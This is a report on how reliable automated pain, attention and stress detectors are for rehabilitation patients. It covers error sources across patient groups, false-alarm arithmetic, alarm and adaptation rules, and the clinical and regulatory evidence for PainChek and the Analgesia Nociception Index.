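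Autistic people may express pain in ways that a detector trained on other people's faces would not recognise, and their expressions vary a good deal. Detectors may also be less reliable for children, because nearly all the volunteers and patients in the main pain datasets were adults, and a child's face has different proportions. Some detectors are trained on newborns, but these would not suit an eight-year-old.

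Developers often intend detectors for patients who cannot rate their own pain. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia project to detect pain from the faces of infants, people with dementia and patients with breathing tubes. The researcher expects people who cannot rate their pain to benefit most. Their results are also the hardest to check, because they can't say when the software is wrong.

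### Where a patient looks

Belopolsky and Perdreau measured more gaze error in people wearing glasses, but the extra error matters mainly near the edge of a screen.

A squint makes the two eyes point in different directions, so a gaze estimator that returns a single direction has to combine them. If one eye turned outwards by 10 degrees and the software averaged the two directions, its estimate would be 5 degrees off, or about 5 cm on a screen 60 cm away. In the earlier example of a patient reading a score 3 cm from the edge, that error could place her estimated gaze off the screen. Calibration with dots could correct this error if the squint stays the same, but not if it comes and goes as the patient tires.

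Visual neglect could cause larger errors in attention detection. After a stroke, usually on the right side of the brain, some patients stop noticing things on their left even though their eyes work. A patient might look at the right half of the screen for the whole session and miss every target on the left. A detector that only distinguishes "screen" from "away" would score this as perfect attention. The software could instead compare the time spent looking at each half. On a 34 cm screen, this could work fairly well even with a gaze error of 4 cm. In severe cases, the head also turns to the right, and the camera may not capture the whole face.

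Autistic patients may listen carefully without looking at the speaker, and some find eye contact distracting. A system that counts looking at an animated coach as attention would penalise them for looking away, even though this may help them concentrate. Reprimands could train them to look at the coach but listen less.

These problems are plausible, but their effect on error rates needs measuring. Leichert and colleagues' study in a sheltered workshop gives some indication, because its gaze threshold suited few of the participants with intellectual disabilities.

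### When the heartbeat no longer reflects stress

In some conditions, HRV does not reflect stress at all. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers fire chaotically, so the heart beats irregularly. Four successive R-R intervals might last 620, 910, 700 and 1,050 ms, which gives an RMSSD of 289 ms. A detector that treats high RMSSD as a sign of calm would classify this patient as deeply relaxed, whatever they felt. Recording a baseline would not help, because the irregularity does not come from the vagus nerve. Atrial fibrillation is also a common cause of stroke, so a neurorehabilitation clinic will see it often.

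If a pacemaker sets every beat at a fixed rate, the intervals between beats barely vary, RMSSD is close to zero, and the patient may look permanently stressed. Some pacemakers speed up when a sensor detects movement, so a rise in heart rate would then show that the patient moved, not necessarily that they were stressed.

Pacemakers may also make heartbeats harder to detect. The method that Prajod and André use to locate R peaks relies on each heartbeat having one main spike whose duration falls within a narrow range, as it does in healthy adults. The spike is usually wider when a pacemaker starts the beat in the lower chambers, and some disorders of the heart's electrical system also widen it. The method could miss these beats or mark them in the wrong place.

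Other drugs and diseases weaken the signal without destroying it. Beta-blockers, common drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease, block much of the sympathetic nerves' effect on the heart, so a patient taking them may feel very stressed while their pulse hardly rises. Long-standing diabetes can damage the autonomic nerves, which lowers HRV and leaves less room for it to fall. A stroke can also lower HRV by damaging the brain regions that regulate the heart. If a patient's RMSSD is already 10 ms at rest, a fall to 7 ms is hard to distinguish from measurement error.

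HRV also declines with age, but this doesn't necessarily make a detector less reliable. Gasparini and colleagues' best method of rescaling the pulse signal, described earlier, worked about as well for older adults as for younger ones. That test was about mental effort in people sitting still, so the result may not apply to older patients with heart disease.

Autistic people may respond differently to the stressor itself. Prajod and André cite a study in which autistic children had a weaker bodily response to being judged by others. WESAD's main stressor is public speaking before a panel, so a detector trained on it might miss stress in these children. However, the cited study measured only the children's response and not a detector's errors.

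Nearly all the stress datasets described earlier contain only healthy people, so their published accuracies don't apply to patients with these conditions. HRV-based stress readings are invalid in patients with a fixed-rate pacemaker or constant atrial fibrillation, and no larger test is needed to establish this. The size of the error in patients who take beta-blockers, have diabetes or have had a stroke is unknown, but testing such patients could measure it.

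### Skin tone and optical pulse readings

Melanin, the pigment that makes skin darker, absorbs some of the light on its way to the blood vessels and back out. The colour change from each heartbeat is therefore smaller on dark skin, while the camera's noise stays the same. This fits Woelk and colleagues' earlier-mentioned finding that their camera did worse on darker skin.

The available numbers come from a wrist monitor, which uses the same principle but has its own light pressed against the skin. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* compares such a monitor with a reference sensor.

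| Skin tone | Average error at rest (beats per minute) | Average error in hard exercise (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Dark | 3.0 | 16.5 |

The groups hardly differ at rest, and a gap of 0.7 beats means little with only eight or nine readings in each group. During hard exercise, the error on dark skin was more than four times as large. A weak signal may be good enough until movement adds noise. If so, tests on seated people would be a poor guide to accuracy during therapy. However, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, describe earlier findings on such sensors as mixed and note that none of those studies measured melanin.

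These figures don't automatically apply to a camera, which works at a distance and in whatever light the room has. The camera's error for each skin tone is hard to calculate, partly because many public datasets record skin tone poorly. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* estimates their participants' skin types on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, but some datasets describe participants only as "Asian", which could mean any of three types, and others give no such information. The estimates may overstate how many light-skinned people the datasets contain.

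HRV is likely to lose more accuracy than the average pulse because it depends on exact beat times. *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a review of smartwatches, describes differences in HRV accuracy by pigmentation as underexplored. Suppose a patient's true RMSSD falls from 40 to 20 ms under stress. By the timing formula given earlier, a camera with a timing error of 10 ms per beat would measure a fall from 47 to 32 ms, or 33%. If darker skin doubled the timing error, the camera would measure a fall from 63 to 53 ms, or 16%. The patient with darker skin would look calmer throughout, and dividing by a resting baseline would not correct the understated fall.

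### When the labels are biased

A detector can also learn to treat groups differently because the people who labelled its training data judged them differently. Green and colleagues cite research showing that stereotypes about sex, such as the idea that men tolerate more pain, can distort clinical judgements. In experiments, observers tended to rate women's pain lower than men's for similar expressions, and white observers needed a stronger grimace to see pain on a Black face than on a white one.

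Suppose two patients both rate their pain at 6 out of 10 and grimace equally. Observers rate the first patient's pain at 6 but the second's at 4, because they underestimate pain in the second patient's group. If the developers count observer ratings of 5 and above as pain, they label the first face "pain" and the second "no pain". A network trained on these labels can detect sex and skin colour from the image, so it can learn to require a stronger grimace from the second group.

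An ordinary test would not expose this bias if the same observers label the test images, because a detector that repeats their mistake would be scored as correct on both patients. It could even be equally accurate in each group and so pass a fairness test. Developers would have to compare the detector's output with what the patients reported to find the bias.

The risk depends on the kind of label. Labels based on the heat or current applied carry the least risk because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the face, although groups may still differ in how much pain they show. Facial coding carries some risk because, although coders judge movements rather than pain, they may see some movements less well on wrinkled or dark skin. Observers' ratings of pain carry the most risk, so checking them against self-report would be most useful, but they are also the most likely choice for patients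 who cannot report their own pain.

### What would reduce these failures

Broadening the training data, the obvious remedy, has uneven effects. Taati and colleagues added 2,895 pairs of artificial pictures of older people to their detector's training data and tested it again on the 95 real older adults. The area under the curve rose from 0.763 to 0.779 for people without dementia and fell from 0.787 to 0.778 for people with it. The overall change, from 0.775 to 0.778, could easily be chance. Average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct at different thresholds, improved significantly, from 0.345 to 0.369.

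Training a detector on faces like the patient's does not guarantee a good result either. Taati and colleagues trained detectors only on artificial faces. When tested on old faces, a detector trained only on old faces scored 0.643, while one trained only on young faces scored 0.695. Results might differ for real older faces, but adding a neglected group to the training data may not be enough to make detectors reliable for that group.

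Reporting errors separately for each group would take much less work. Bouazizi and colleagues tested their pain detector on 82 women and 58 men aged 18 to 66 from five ethnic groups, but published only pooled results. The detector identified 117 of 146 pain sequences, or 80%. They could have reported that share for each sex, age range and ethnic group without recruiting anyone else. The figures for smaller groups would have been rough, but they might have revealed a large failure, and other researchers could have combined them with their own. Even a study of 15 people could usefully list each person's results, to show whether the detector did no better than chance on anyone.

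The remaining option is to switch off a detector for patients whose signal is invalid. A therapist can check the medical record for a pacemaker or atrial fibrillation before the first session and turn off the stress detector, leaving the exercise and the other detectors running. This only works for known problems. Farahani and colleagues built a monitor to catch the others automatically. It checks whether a person's heart rate, skin conductance and temperature vary together in their usual way, and withholds the stress result if they do not. For the person whose stress the detector had missed entirely, the monitor withheld the results for three of the 21 windows and let the other 18 wrong results through.

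Developers also need to exclude from use the kinds of patients they excluded from testing. This is hard when people were excluded because their faces showed no reaction, as some BioVid volunteers were, because a therapist cannot identify such patients from a medical record. A short trial with the patient's own pain ratings could identify some of them, and adapting the detector with such ratings may help others. In Hihn and colleagues' tests, a few labelled examples improved the results for more than nine people in ten. Neither option is available for patients who cannot give ratings, so the therapist would have to keep judging their pain in person.

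## What do the error rates mean during a therapy session?

Even a detector that suits the patient can be wrong most of the time when it reports pain, because a patient is usually in pain for only a small part of a session. The harm from these mistakes depends on how the system responds, for example by speaking to the patient or changing the exercise.

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a detector gives one answer for every ten seconds of a session, the patient is in pain in 5% of these windows, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 78%. These numbers are assumed, although 78% is also the accuracy of the rehabilitation trainer's pain detector.

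Out of 1,000 windows, 50 contain pain, and the detector catches 39 of them. It also reports pain in 22% of the 950 pain-free windows, which adds 209 false alarms. Only 39 of its 248 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of windows that contain pain.

| Windows with pain | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are correct |
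|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 78% | 16% |
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 19% |
| 5% | 78% | 95% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 30% | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| 50% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

When pain is rare, raising specificity helps far more than raising sensitivity, because pain-free windows outnumber painful ones by 19 to one. The last row is typical of a test on BioVid, where half the clips show pain. A detector's positive predictive value could fall from 78% there to 16% in therapy, even if the detector worked equally well on every face.

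An alarm still raises the chance that the patient is in pain from 5% to 16%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1.5%. A 16% chance might be a good reason for a therapist to glance at the patient, but it is too low for a coach to announce that the patient is in pain.

The trainer's classifier produces a result for every frame, so a 15-minute session at 25 frames a second produces 22,500 results. If 5% of the frames show pain, the assumed detector wrongly reports pain in about 4,700 of the others. The trainer needs a rule to reduce these reports to a few remarks.

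### Waiting for more evidence

A system can wait until several windows give the same result before it acts. The next table compares three rules, again with pain in 5% of cases. It assumes that any pain lasts for all three windows and that a mistake in one window does not change the chance of a mistake in the next.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Pain caught | False alarms in pain-free periods | Alarms that are correct | Earliest alarm |
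|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window shows pain | 78% | 22% | 16% | 10 seconds |
| Two of three windows show pain | 88% | 12% | 27% | 20 seconds |
| Three in a row show pain | 47% | 1% | 70% | 30 seconds |

With the strictest rule, most alarms are correct, but the rule misses more than half of the pain and takes half a minute to respond. It would also miss any pain that lasts only a few seconds, such as a twinge at the top of a lift.

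Real mistakes tend to repeat, so the actual gain is smaller. If a patient's naturally low brow causes a mistake in one window, it will probably cause one in the next. If every mistake lasted for all three windows, both of the slower rules would give the same results as the single window, but later.

Consecutive video frames are even more alike. If their errors were independent, a majority vote over one second of video would be wrong only about once in 1,000 times. Yet most video systems that process an entire 5.5-second BioVid clip still get more than a fifth of the clips wrong. A standard formula shows why. If the errors in any two of n frames have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging this many independent frames:

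n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 25 frames in a second are worth about two independent ones. With 0.9, they are worth 1.1.

Requiring apparent pain to last a full second would still exclude blinks and most lip movements made while speaking, but not the strained face of someone lifting a weak arm for four seconds.

Overlapping windows have the same weakness. *An Automatic and Multi-Modal System for Continuous Pain Intensity Monitoring* (Othman, 2023) used sliding ten-second windows to track pain in the X-ITE recordings, where "no pain" is the most common label. If a new window starts every second, three alarms in a row cover only 12 seconds of video, and each shares nine seconds with the next.

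Smoothing is a gentler alternative to a strict count. Suppose each new score is 70% of the previous score plus 30% of the latest reading, and pain makes the readings jump from 0 to 1. The smoothed score passes 0.5 at the second reading and 0.9 at the seventh. If there is a reading for every video frame, the score passes both levels in under a third of a second. If there is one every ten seconds, it takes 20 seconds to pass the first and 70 to pass the second. The score falls just as slowly afterwards, so the coach might suggest a break after the pain has passed.

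### Three detectors at once

A system that monitors pain, attention and stress can raise a false alarm in three ways. Suppose each detector is wrong in 10% of the windows in which the patient is comfortable, attentive and calm, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 73%, so 27% of these windows contain at least one false alarm. If the system reports once a minute, an uneventful 15-minute session would have about four such windows on average, and fewer than one session in 100 would have none.

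The detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The pain and attention detectors use the same image, so a turned head can mislead both, and effort changes both the face and the heartbeat. If all three detectors were always wrong at the same moments, only 10% of windows would contain a false alarm, but each of those windows would contain three. A patient who was working hard might then be told they were distracted, stressed and in pain.

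### What each mistake does to the patient

Missed pain is most serious when the patient is moving against a load. If a shoulder starts to hurt, the patient may steer the handle around the painful part of the movement. Without a pain signal, the trainer's robot could treat this as an error and push the arm back towards the position that hurts. Most patients could say that it hurts or let go, but a patient who cannot speak after a stroke and whose hand is strapped to the handle might be unable to do either.

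A false pain alarm may lead the system to ease the exercise needlessly. This does little harm once, but repeated false alarms could result in too much assistance. *Socially interactive agents for robotic neurorehabilitation training* explains that too much assistance lets patients slack, and that a robot that prevents every error makes the exercise less useful, because the brain relearns a movement partly by correcting errors. The patient might not complain, because an exercise that is too easy is comfortable.

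A false stress alarm matters mainly if the system announces it. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a review, raises the concern that notifications in a smartwatch study of 32 teachers may increase stress if no help follows. This is a stated risk, not a measured effect. But a patient who is wrongly told they are stressed may start to worry about how they are doing, and worry can speed up the heart. The next reading might then correctly detect stress that the false alarm caused.

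### Systems that adapted to body signals

In *Psychophysiological Measurements in a Biocooperative Feedback Loop for Upper Extremity Rehabilitation* (2011), Novak, Mihelj and colleagues tested a therapy robot that used heart rate, skin conductance, breathing and skin temperature to adjust the difficulty of an arm exercise. The participants were healthy people and patients with weakness on one side of the body. The researchers defined accuracy as the share of times the system's choice matched what the person wanted.

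| Information used | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Body signals | about 60% | about 60% |
| Body signals, with gradual adjustment to the person | 76.4% | 68.8% |
| Task performance | about 82% | about 82% |
| Task performance and body signals | 84.7% | 89.4% |

For patients, adding body signals to task performance cut wrong choices from about 18 in 100 to 11, a useful gain and a larger one than for healthy people. The researchers still concluded that body signals were not reliable as the main source of information, and they questioned whether the gain justified a more complex system.

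A later study gives another reason for caution. In *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame* (Darzi, McCrea and Novak, 2021), 50 students played Pong by tilting an arm-tracking device. The game adjusted ball speed and paddle size every two minutes. One group chose the changes and another got random ones. For the other three groups, the game based the changes on the score alone, the score and a personality questionnaire, or the score, questionnaire and body signals.

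The classifier that used all the data matched players' wishes 84.1% of the time on earlier recordings, but in live play it matched them 62.5% of the time for ball speed and 55.0% for paddle size. Darzi and colleagues found no software fault and mainly attribute the drop to the wider range of speeds and paddle sizes in the live game. The classifier was more accurate than the one that used only the score, which matched players' wishes 53.7% and 46.2% of the time, but the people who played with it did not report a better experience. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

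A dance game from November 2026 comes closer to the systems in this report, because it uses the face and HRV. In *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues sort the player's emotion into negative, neutral or positive and combine it with a movement score:

| Emotion | Poor movement | Below average | Average | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Easier | Easier | Easier | No change | No change |
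| Neutral | Easier | Easier | No change | No change | Harder |
| Positive | Easier | No change | No change | Harder | Harder |

No column contains both "easier" and "harder", so a misread face can cause or prevent a change in difficulty but never reverse its direction. This sensibly limits the damage from an unreliable detector. The rules would need adapting for patients, though, because someone who performed excellently despite visible pain would continue at the same load, and someone who hid the pain behind a neutral face would get a harder exercise.

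Ten healthy adults played the adaptive game and ten played at a fixed difficulty. The adaptive group reported a lower workload (45.0 against 55.2), and all of them finished the 15 minutes, while the fixed-difficulty group averaged 13.5 minutes. Zhao and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot show that sensing emotion helped, because adapting to performance alone might have worked equally well. The adaptive group also moved more accurately, but this is hard to interpret because the easier settings slowed the music and relaxed the standard for a good rating.

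A fairer comparison would give a control group the same kind of changes without basing them on the participants' own signals. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) reviews 27 systems, most of which use brain signals, and describes two relevant tests. In one, all 24 participants received fake feedback and improved anyway. In the other, people whose difficulty level changed independently of their brain signals improved about as much as people whose level changed in response to them. Part of the benefit in therapy may also come from variety or from the belief that a machine is responding.

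Correct detection doesn't guarantee a good result either. One system in the review detected the right moment and stimulated the brain on time, but memory got worse in the participants who had been best at the task.

### How much error users accept

Researchers can measure tolerance for errors without building a detector. They ask players how they want a game's difficulty to change, then ignore the answer a set share of the time. Novak, Nagle and Riener (2014), in *Linking Recognition Accuracy and User Experience in an Affective Feedback Loop*, tested 261 players this way and concluded that a game must get at least 80% of its changes right for users to accept it. McCrea, Geršak and Novak (2017), in *Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy*, tentatively put the acceptable range at 70% to 80% after a test with 80 players. Most of those players could tell apart two versions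 whose accuracy differed by 16.7 percentage points.

The 2014 figure may be too low. According to a later paper from the same group, over 40% of those players dropped out, and more did so when accuracy was low, so the ratings came disproportionately from people who tolerated mistakes.

That later paper, *Effects of adaptation accuracy and magnitude in affect-aware difficulty adaptation* (Novak, Hass and colleagues, 2023), describes a more controlled test. The researchers fitted 112 students with sensors that recorded nothing and told them a computer task was adapting to their bodies. Accuracy started between 50% and 80% and rose by ten points in each of the next two rounds. Each ten-point rise increased the students' sense of competence by about half a point on a scale from 2 to 14, but their enjoyment did not change.

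The students tended to want a harder task, but low accuracy also kept the difficulty down. For every ten points of accuracy lost, the average difficulty was 0.3 levels lower on a ten-level scale. This is some of the best evidence here on tasks being made easier when they don't need to be, although it comes from healthy students at a computer.

Students who started at 80% accuracy did not rate the system significantly higher than those who started at 50%. People apparently can't judge a system without something to compare it with. The favourable questionnaires from the trainer's 18 students are therefore weak evidence of how well its detectors worked, and a patient's satisfaction with the only system they have used would be equally weak.

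None of these thresholds applies directly to pain. If a game is 80% accurate, one in five of its changes is wrong, but the next change can undo the mistake. A coach that spoke at every alarm from the assumed 78% detector would be wrong roughly five times in six. Novak and colleagues also suggest that when mistakes have serious consequences, users may find any accuracy below a high level, such as 95%, equally unacceptable.

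### Asking the patient first

A system could ask "Does that hurt?" before it changes anything. After a false alarm, the patient would then only have to answer a question, rather than being switched to an easier exercise unnecessarily. *Real-Time Stress Monitoring, Detection, and Management in College Students* (2025) describes a watch app that works this way. It asks about stress after a period of raised heart rate, and counts a detected event only if the user confirms it.

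People answer such questions, at least in daily life. *Validity and Feasibility of the Monitoring and Modeling Family Eating Dynamics System* reports on a smartwatch that asked people whether they were eating whenever it detected eating movements. They answered 395 of 461 questions and confirmed 76.5% of the detections they were asked about. Among people who received at least three questions, the share of correct detections ranged from 30% to 100%, so the answers also showed for whom the detector worked well. However, it is easier for people to say whether they are eating than whether they are stressed.

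Even when the detector is right, an answer can also show that help is unnecessary. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (2025), two researchers logged 98 events that their wearables had prompted. They classed only 43 as negative and wanted a chatbot's help with 22. One wanted help with a third of the events and the other with about an eighth. The sample is tiny and the participants designed the study themselves, but the difference between them suggests that a fixed response to every stress alarm would often be unwelcome.

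The patient's answer should usually override the detector. *Mitigating data quality challenges in ambulatory wrist-worn wearable monitoring* describes a participant who relabelled a detected stress event as not stressful. When the app asked what had been happening, the participant reported a demanding and slightly unpleasant mental task. The body's response may well have been real, but the participant did not consider it stress, and a coach that insisted otherwise would not have helped.

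I think the system should always stop or ease the movement when a patient reports pain, whatever the detector's output. If the patient denies pain, the system should cancel the alarm but should not make the exercise harder based on that answer, because some patients hide pain to please the therapist.

Asking the patient about every alarm would be too disruptive. With ten-second windows and the assumed 78% detector, a 15-minute session produces about 22 alarms, or one question about every 40 seconds. Each question interrupts the exercise, and a patient who keeps answering "no" may stop thinking before answering.

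Developers often limit the number of questions. The Fitbit study in *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) sent five to seven stress questions a day, at least 45 minutes apart. That spacing would allow only one question in a typical therapy session. A three-minute gap would allow about five, but if a false alarm triggered a question just before real pain began, the system would have to wait before asking again. A button marked "this hurts" would avoid this problem because the patient could press it at any time. The patient could also use it to report pain that the detector had missed, which would not trigger a question. For patients who can use it, the button may be more useful than a better detector.

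### Staying silent, making small changes and calling a therapist

A system can also give no result when its signal is poor. Kulkarni and Kuber found only a handful of systems that rejected or corrected bad signals during use, and none that had shown its method to work under realistic noise. Zhao and colleagues give HRV less weight as the player moves more, but even at the highest level of movement, HRV keeps at least half of its quality weight. That seems too much for readings taken while someone is jumping.

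Giving no reading is safe only if the rest of the system treats it as missing information. Suppose a software coach needs three seconds of apparent pain before it speaks, and the patient grimaces for two seconds and then turns away. If the software counts the missing face as "no pain", the count returns to zero. It would be better to pause the count and, if the face stays out of view, ask the patient how they are. The screen should also show that there is no reading, so that nobody assumes the patient is comfortable. The drawback of withholding readings is that the system may not respond when the patient needs it most.

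Small, reversible changes limit the harm from any remaining mistakes. *Multimodal Sensing and Digital Biomarkers in Virtual Reality-Based Cognitive Rehabilitation* suggests responding to signs of overload with a short pause or a simpler task instead of ending the exercise. When the dance game makes play easier, it typically lowers the standard for each rating by three percentage points, and it changes the tempo only between songs. It also waits a set time between changes.

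Larger changes in difficulty reach the right level sooner when the system is correct. In the 2023 experiment by Novak and colleagues, students whose task difficulty changed by three levels at a time needed fewer increases to reach a similar average difficulty. The researchers warn that large changes could overshoot in other tasks. For a patient with a painful joint, I would accept a large decrease in difficulty but only small increases.

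Small mistakes can still accumulate. If an exercise starts at level 5 of 10 and a false alarm lowers it by one level every three minutes, the patient is at level 1 after 12 minutes. A system needs a way to raise the level again, for example when the patient performs well and reports no pain.

HRV is a particularly poor trigger for changing rehabilitation. *Decision-centered wearable biosensors for personalized rehabilitation* advises against using any single HRV threshold as a universal reason to do so, because many things besides stress affect the reading.

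For patients who cannot answer questions or press a button, the system could alert a therapist instead. If one therapist supervised ten patients at home and received every alarm from the assumed 78% detector, about 220 would arrive in 15 minutes, or one every four seconds, which is too many to check. The three-in-a-row rule would reduce this to about ten alarms, seven of them correct, if the detector's mistakes were independent. The therapist could check ten video feeds in that time, but would still have to look in on the patients without alarms, because the rule would miss more than half of the painful periods.

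## What clinical evidence and legal rules apply to use with patients?

Nursing homes use software to check residents' faces for signs of pain. The best-documented product is PainChek, a phone and tablet app for people who cannot reliably say whether they are in pain, most of whom have dementia. Unlike the rehabilitation trainer's webcam, PainChek relies on a carer for most of the pain score.

### What PainChek's camera contributes

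The app scans the face for three seconds and checks for nine facial movements linked to pain. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign present adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 to 42 severe pain.

The camera therefore contributes only a small part of the score. If the face showed all nine signs and the carer ticked nothing, the score would be 9, or mild pain. Six facial signs alone would count as no pain. A resident whose face never moves can still reach "severe" through the checklist, which is an advantage over the detectors described so far. But research on PainChek mostly concerns a carer using a structured checklist, so it gives developers little evidence about how a camera would perform alone.

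### How well it agrees with other scales

The main US study took place in five nursing homes. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, one with PainChek and one with the Abbey Pain Scale, an observer's rating that doesn't use software. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a support page that also covers the study, gives these results for 103 residents:

| Pain level | Agreement | 95% confidence interval | Target set in advance | Outcome |
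|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 88.7% to 96.8% | Lower limit above 85% | Met |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0% to 76.1% | Lower limit above 73% | Missed |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4% to 86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Met |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7% to 100% | Estimate above 73% | Met |

Moderate and severe pain had easier targets. Under the rule for mild pain, both would have missed.

When raters repeated the PainChek assessment, the two results fell in the same category 66.7% of the time. Only a quarter of the "severe" results were severe again. The Abbey scale's scores were less consistent than PainChek's (0.59 versus 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect), so some of the disagreement between the two tools may be due to the Abbey scale's inconsistency.

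In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) report predictive values of 75.5% for no pain and 38.3% for severe pain in the same study. If "predictive value" has its usual meaning here, about a quarter of PainChek's "no pain" results came from residents whom the other rater judged to be in pain. Mak and colleagues attribute the low value for severe pain to how rarely severe pain occurred.

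Hospital wards are a harder test for PainChek because staff there may not know how a patient usually behaves. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) reports a study of the app in 63 people with dementia at two London hospitals. Its scores correlated with those of PAINAD, another observer scale, at 0.79 after patients had moved and 0.53 at rest. Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable on such wards.

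I am less sure about PainChek's pain categories. In patients at rest, PainChek detected some pain in 14% of assessments, while the Abbey scale detected it in 43% of patients and PAINAD in 40%. PainChek and the Abbey scale put 60% of patients in the same category, but a tool that always gave a result of "no pain" would have matched the Abbey scale 57% of the time. The cut-offs came from work in care homes and may be too high for hospital patients.

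Agreement between two PainChek raters has the same problem. In assessments at rest, they chose the same category 78% of the time, but chance alone would give about 75% because they scored nearly everyone as "no pain". Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was only 0.15. Sampson and colleagues gave more weight to a related statistic that is less distorted by uneven categories, which was 0.76.

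PainChek has had close ties to much of this research. Mak and colleagues' study has five authors, two of whom list the company as their affiliation. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), an earlier test on 22 British residents, also has five authors, including the same two. Sampson and colleagues all work for a university or a hospital trust, which makes their less favourable results useful. According to PainChek, Australia's health department funded a national rollout of the app from 2019.

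### Where regulators allow it

In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of the PainChek Adult app and created a new category of medical device for it. The order (FDA, 2025) limits the app's use to non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. The app is available only on prescription, and trained staff must interpret its output alongside other clinical information.

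The new category covers software for conscious adults who cannot communicate their current pain. Developers of later products in this category must show that the software is accurate and repeatable in its intended patients under realistic conditions. The labels must describe the people whose data was used to train the software and the people for whom it may not work. A coach for stroke patients who can speak falls outside this category, so its developers could not simply present it as equivalent to PainChek.

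Elsewhere, the app faced lighter checks before entering the market. Sampson and colleagues report that Europe and Australia cleared it as a class I device, the lowest-risk class. Brett and Severn report the same class for Canada, where regulators cleared it in November 2020. PainChek also lists clearances in the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Singapore and Malaysia.

None of these approvals covers automatic pain detection during exercise in a rehabilitation clinic. The US study also excluded anyone with facial palsy or another condition that limits expression, which would rule out many stroke patients.

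### A heart monitor, asleep and awake

Anaesthetists cannot ask an unconscious patient about pain, and giving too much painkiller is dangerous. The Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) is a commercial monitor that uses heart-rate variability. It measures how strongly heart rate varies with breathing, a sign of parasympathetic activity, and converts this to a score from 0 (strong response to injury) to 100 (no response).

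Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Pain Assessment Using the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI)*, pooled studies of patients under general anaesthesia. For painful events such as the first incision, the index had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 93%. These figures come from three studies with 114 patients, and Kim and colleagues rate the evidence as very low quality. The figures also fit poorly with the pooled diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of an alarm with and without pain. The two percentages imply a ratio of about 57, but the published value is 2.32. For predicting pain after the operation, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 51%, so the index flagged about half of the patients who were not in pain.

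The Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) is a poor measure of pain in people who are awake. Baroni, Abreu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison between Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) and self-reported measures for diagnosing pain*, found 16 studies that compared the index with patients' own reports. The pooled correlation with pain ratings was −0.10 in recovery rooms and −0.09 for electric shocks, so the index accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings.

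Results varied widely around the average. The correlation was −0.71 in one study in the review and essentially zero in another. In two French studies, a simple cut-off separated patients with more than mild pain from the rest with sensitivity and specificity of roughly 80% or more, but in an Australian study both were near 50%. Differences in anaesthetic drugs or in how awake the patients were might explain some of this variation, but a therapist would have no way of knowing which result applied to a particular patient.

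One small experiment in the review suggests that anticipation alone can lower the index. Twenty students received a painful shock they expected, a painful shock they did not expect, a harmless stimulus and a sham. The index fell after all four and could not be used to tell them apart. Patients in therapy anticipate, talk, worry and exercise, whereas anaesthetised patients do none of these, and a ventilator often keeps their breathing regular.

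### Do patients do better?

A pain monitor helps a patient only if it leads someone to treat the pain better. Even close agreement between the monitor and another pain scale cannot show that this happens.

Researchers have run the necessary trials on the ANI and its competitors, and the results are mostly disappointing. *Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (Snoek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) combined 38 randomised trials with 3,412 patients. Of five types of monitor, only the one that measures the pupil reduced opioid use during surgery, and its patients took longer to be ready to leave the recovery unit. *Decision Support Tools for Adjusting Perioperative Opioid Dosing* (Sunde, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) found that doses guided by a monitor did not significantly change pain, opioid use or side effects in the day after surgery.

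*Analgesia Nociception Index Monitoring in Management of Perioperative Analgesia*, a 2025 study of knee replacements, reports lower pain scores and a shorter stay in the recovery unit when anaesthetists used the index. *Nociception monitors vs. standard practice for titration of opioid administration*, an older analysis of 21 trials, found less opioid use during surgery but no clear difference in pain. I would give more weight to the pooled trials than to one knee study, especially because *Usefulness of analgesia nociception index*, which pooled only trials of this index, found no difference in pain scores or recovery.

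PainChek has far more users than the ANI trials had patients, but the evidence of its benefit is weaker. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia*, analysed 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 residents. Residents marked as distressed had 12 times the odds of a moderate or severe pain score. Hoti and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because "distressed" is one of the items in the score.

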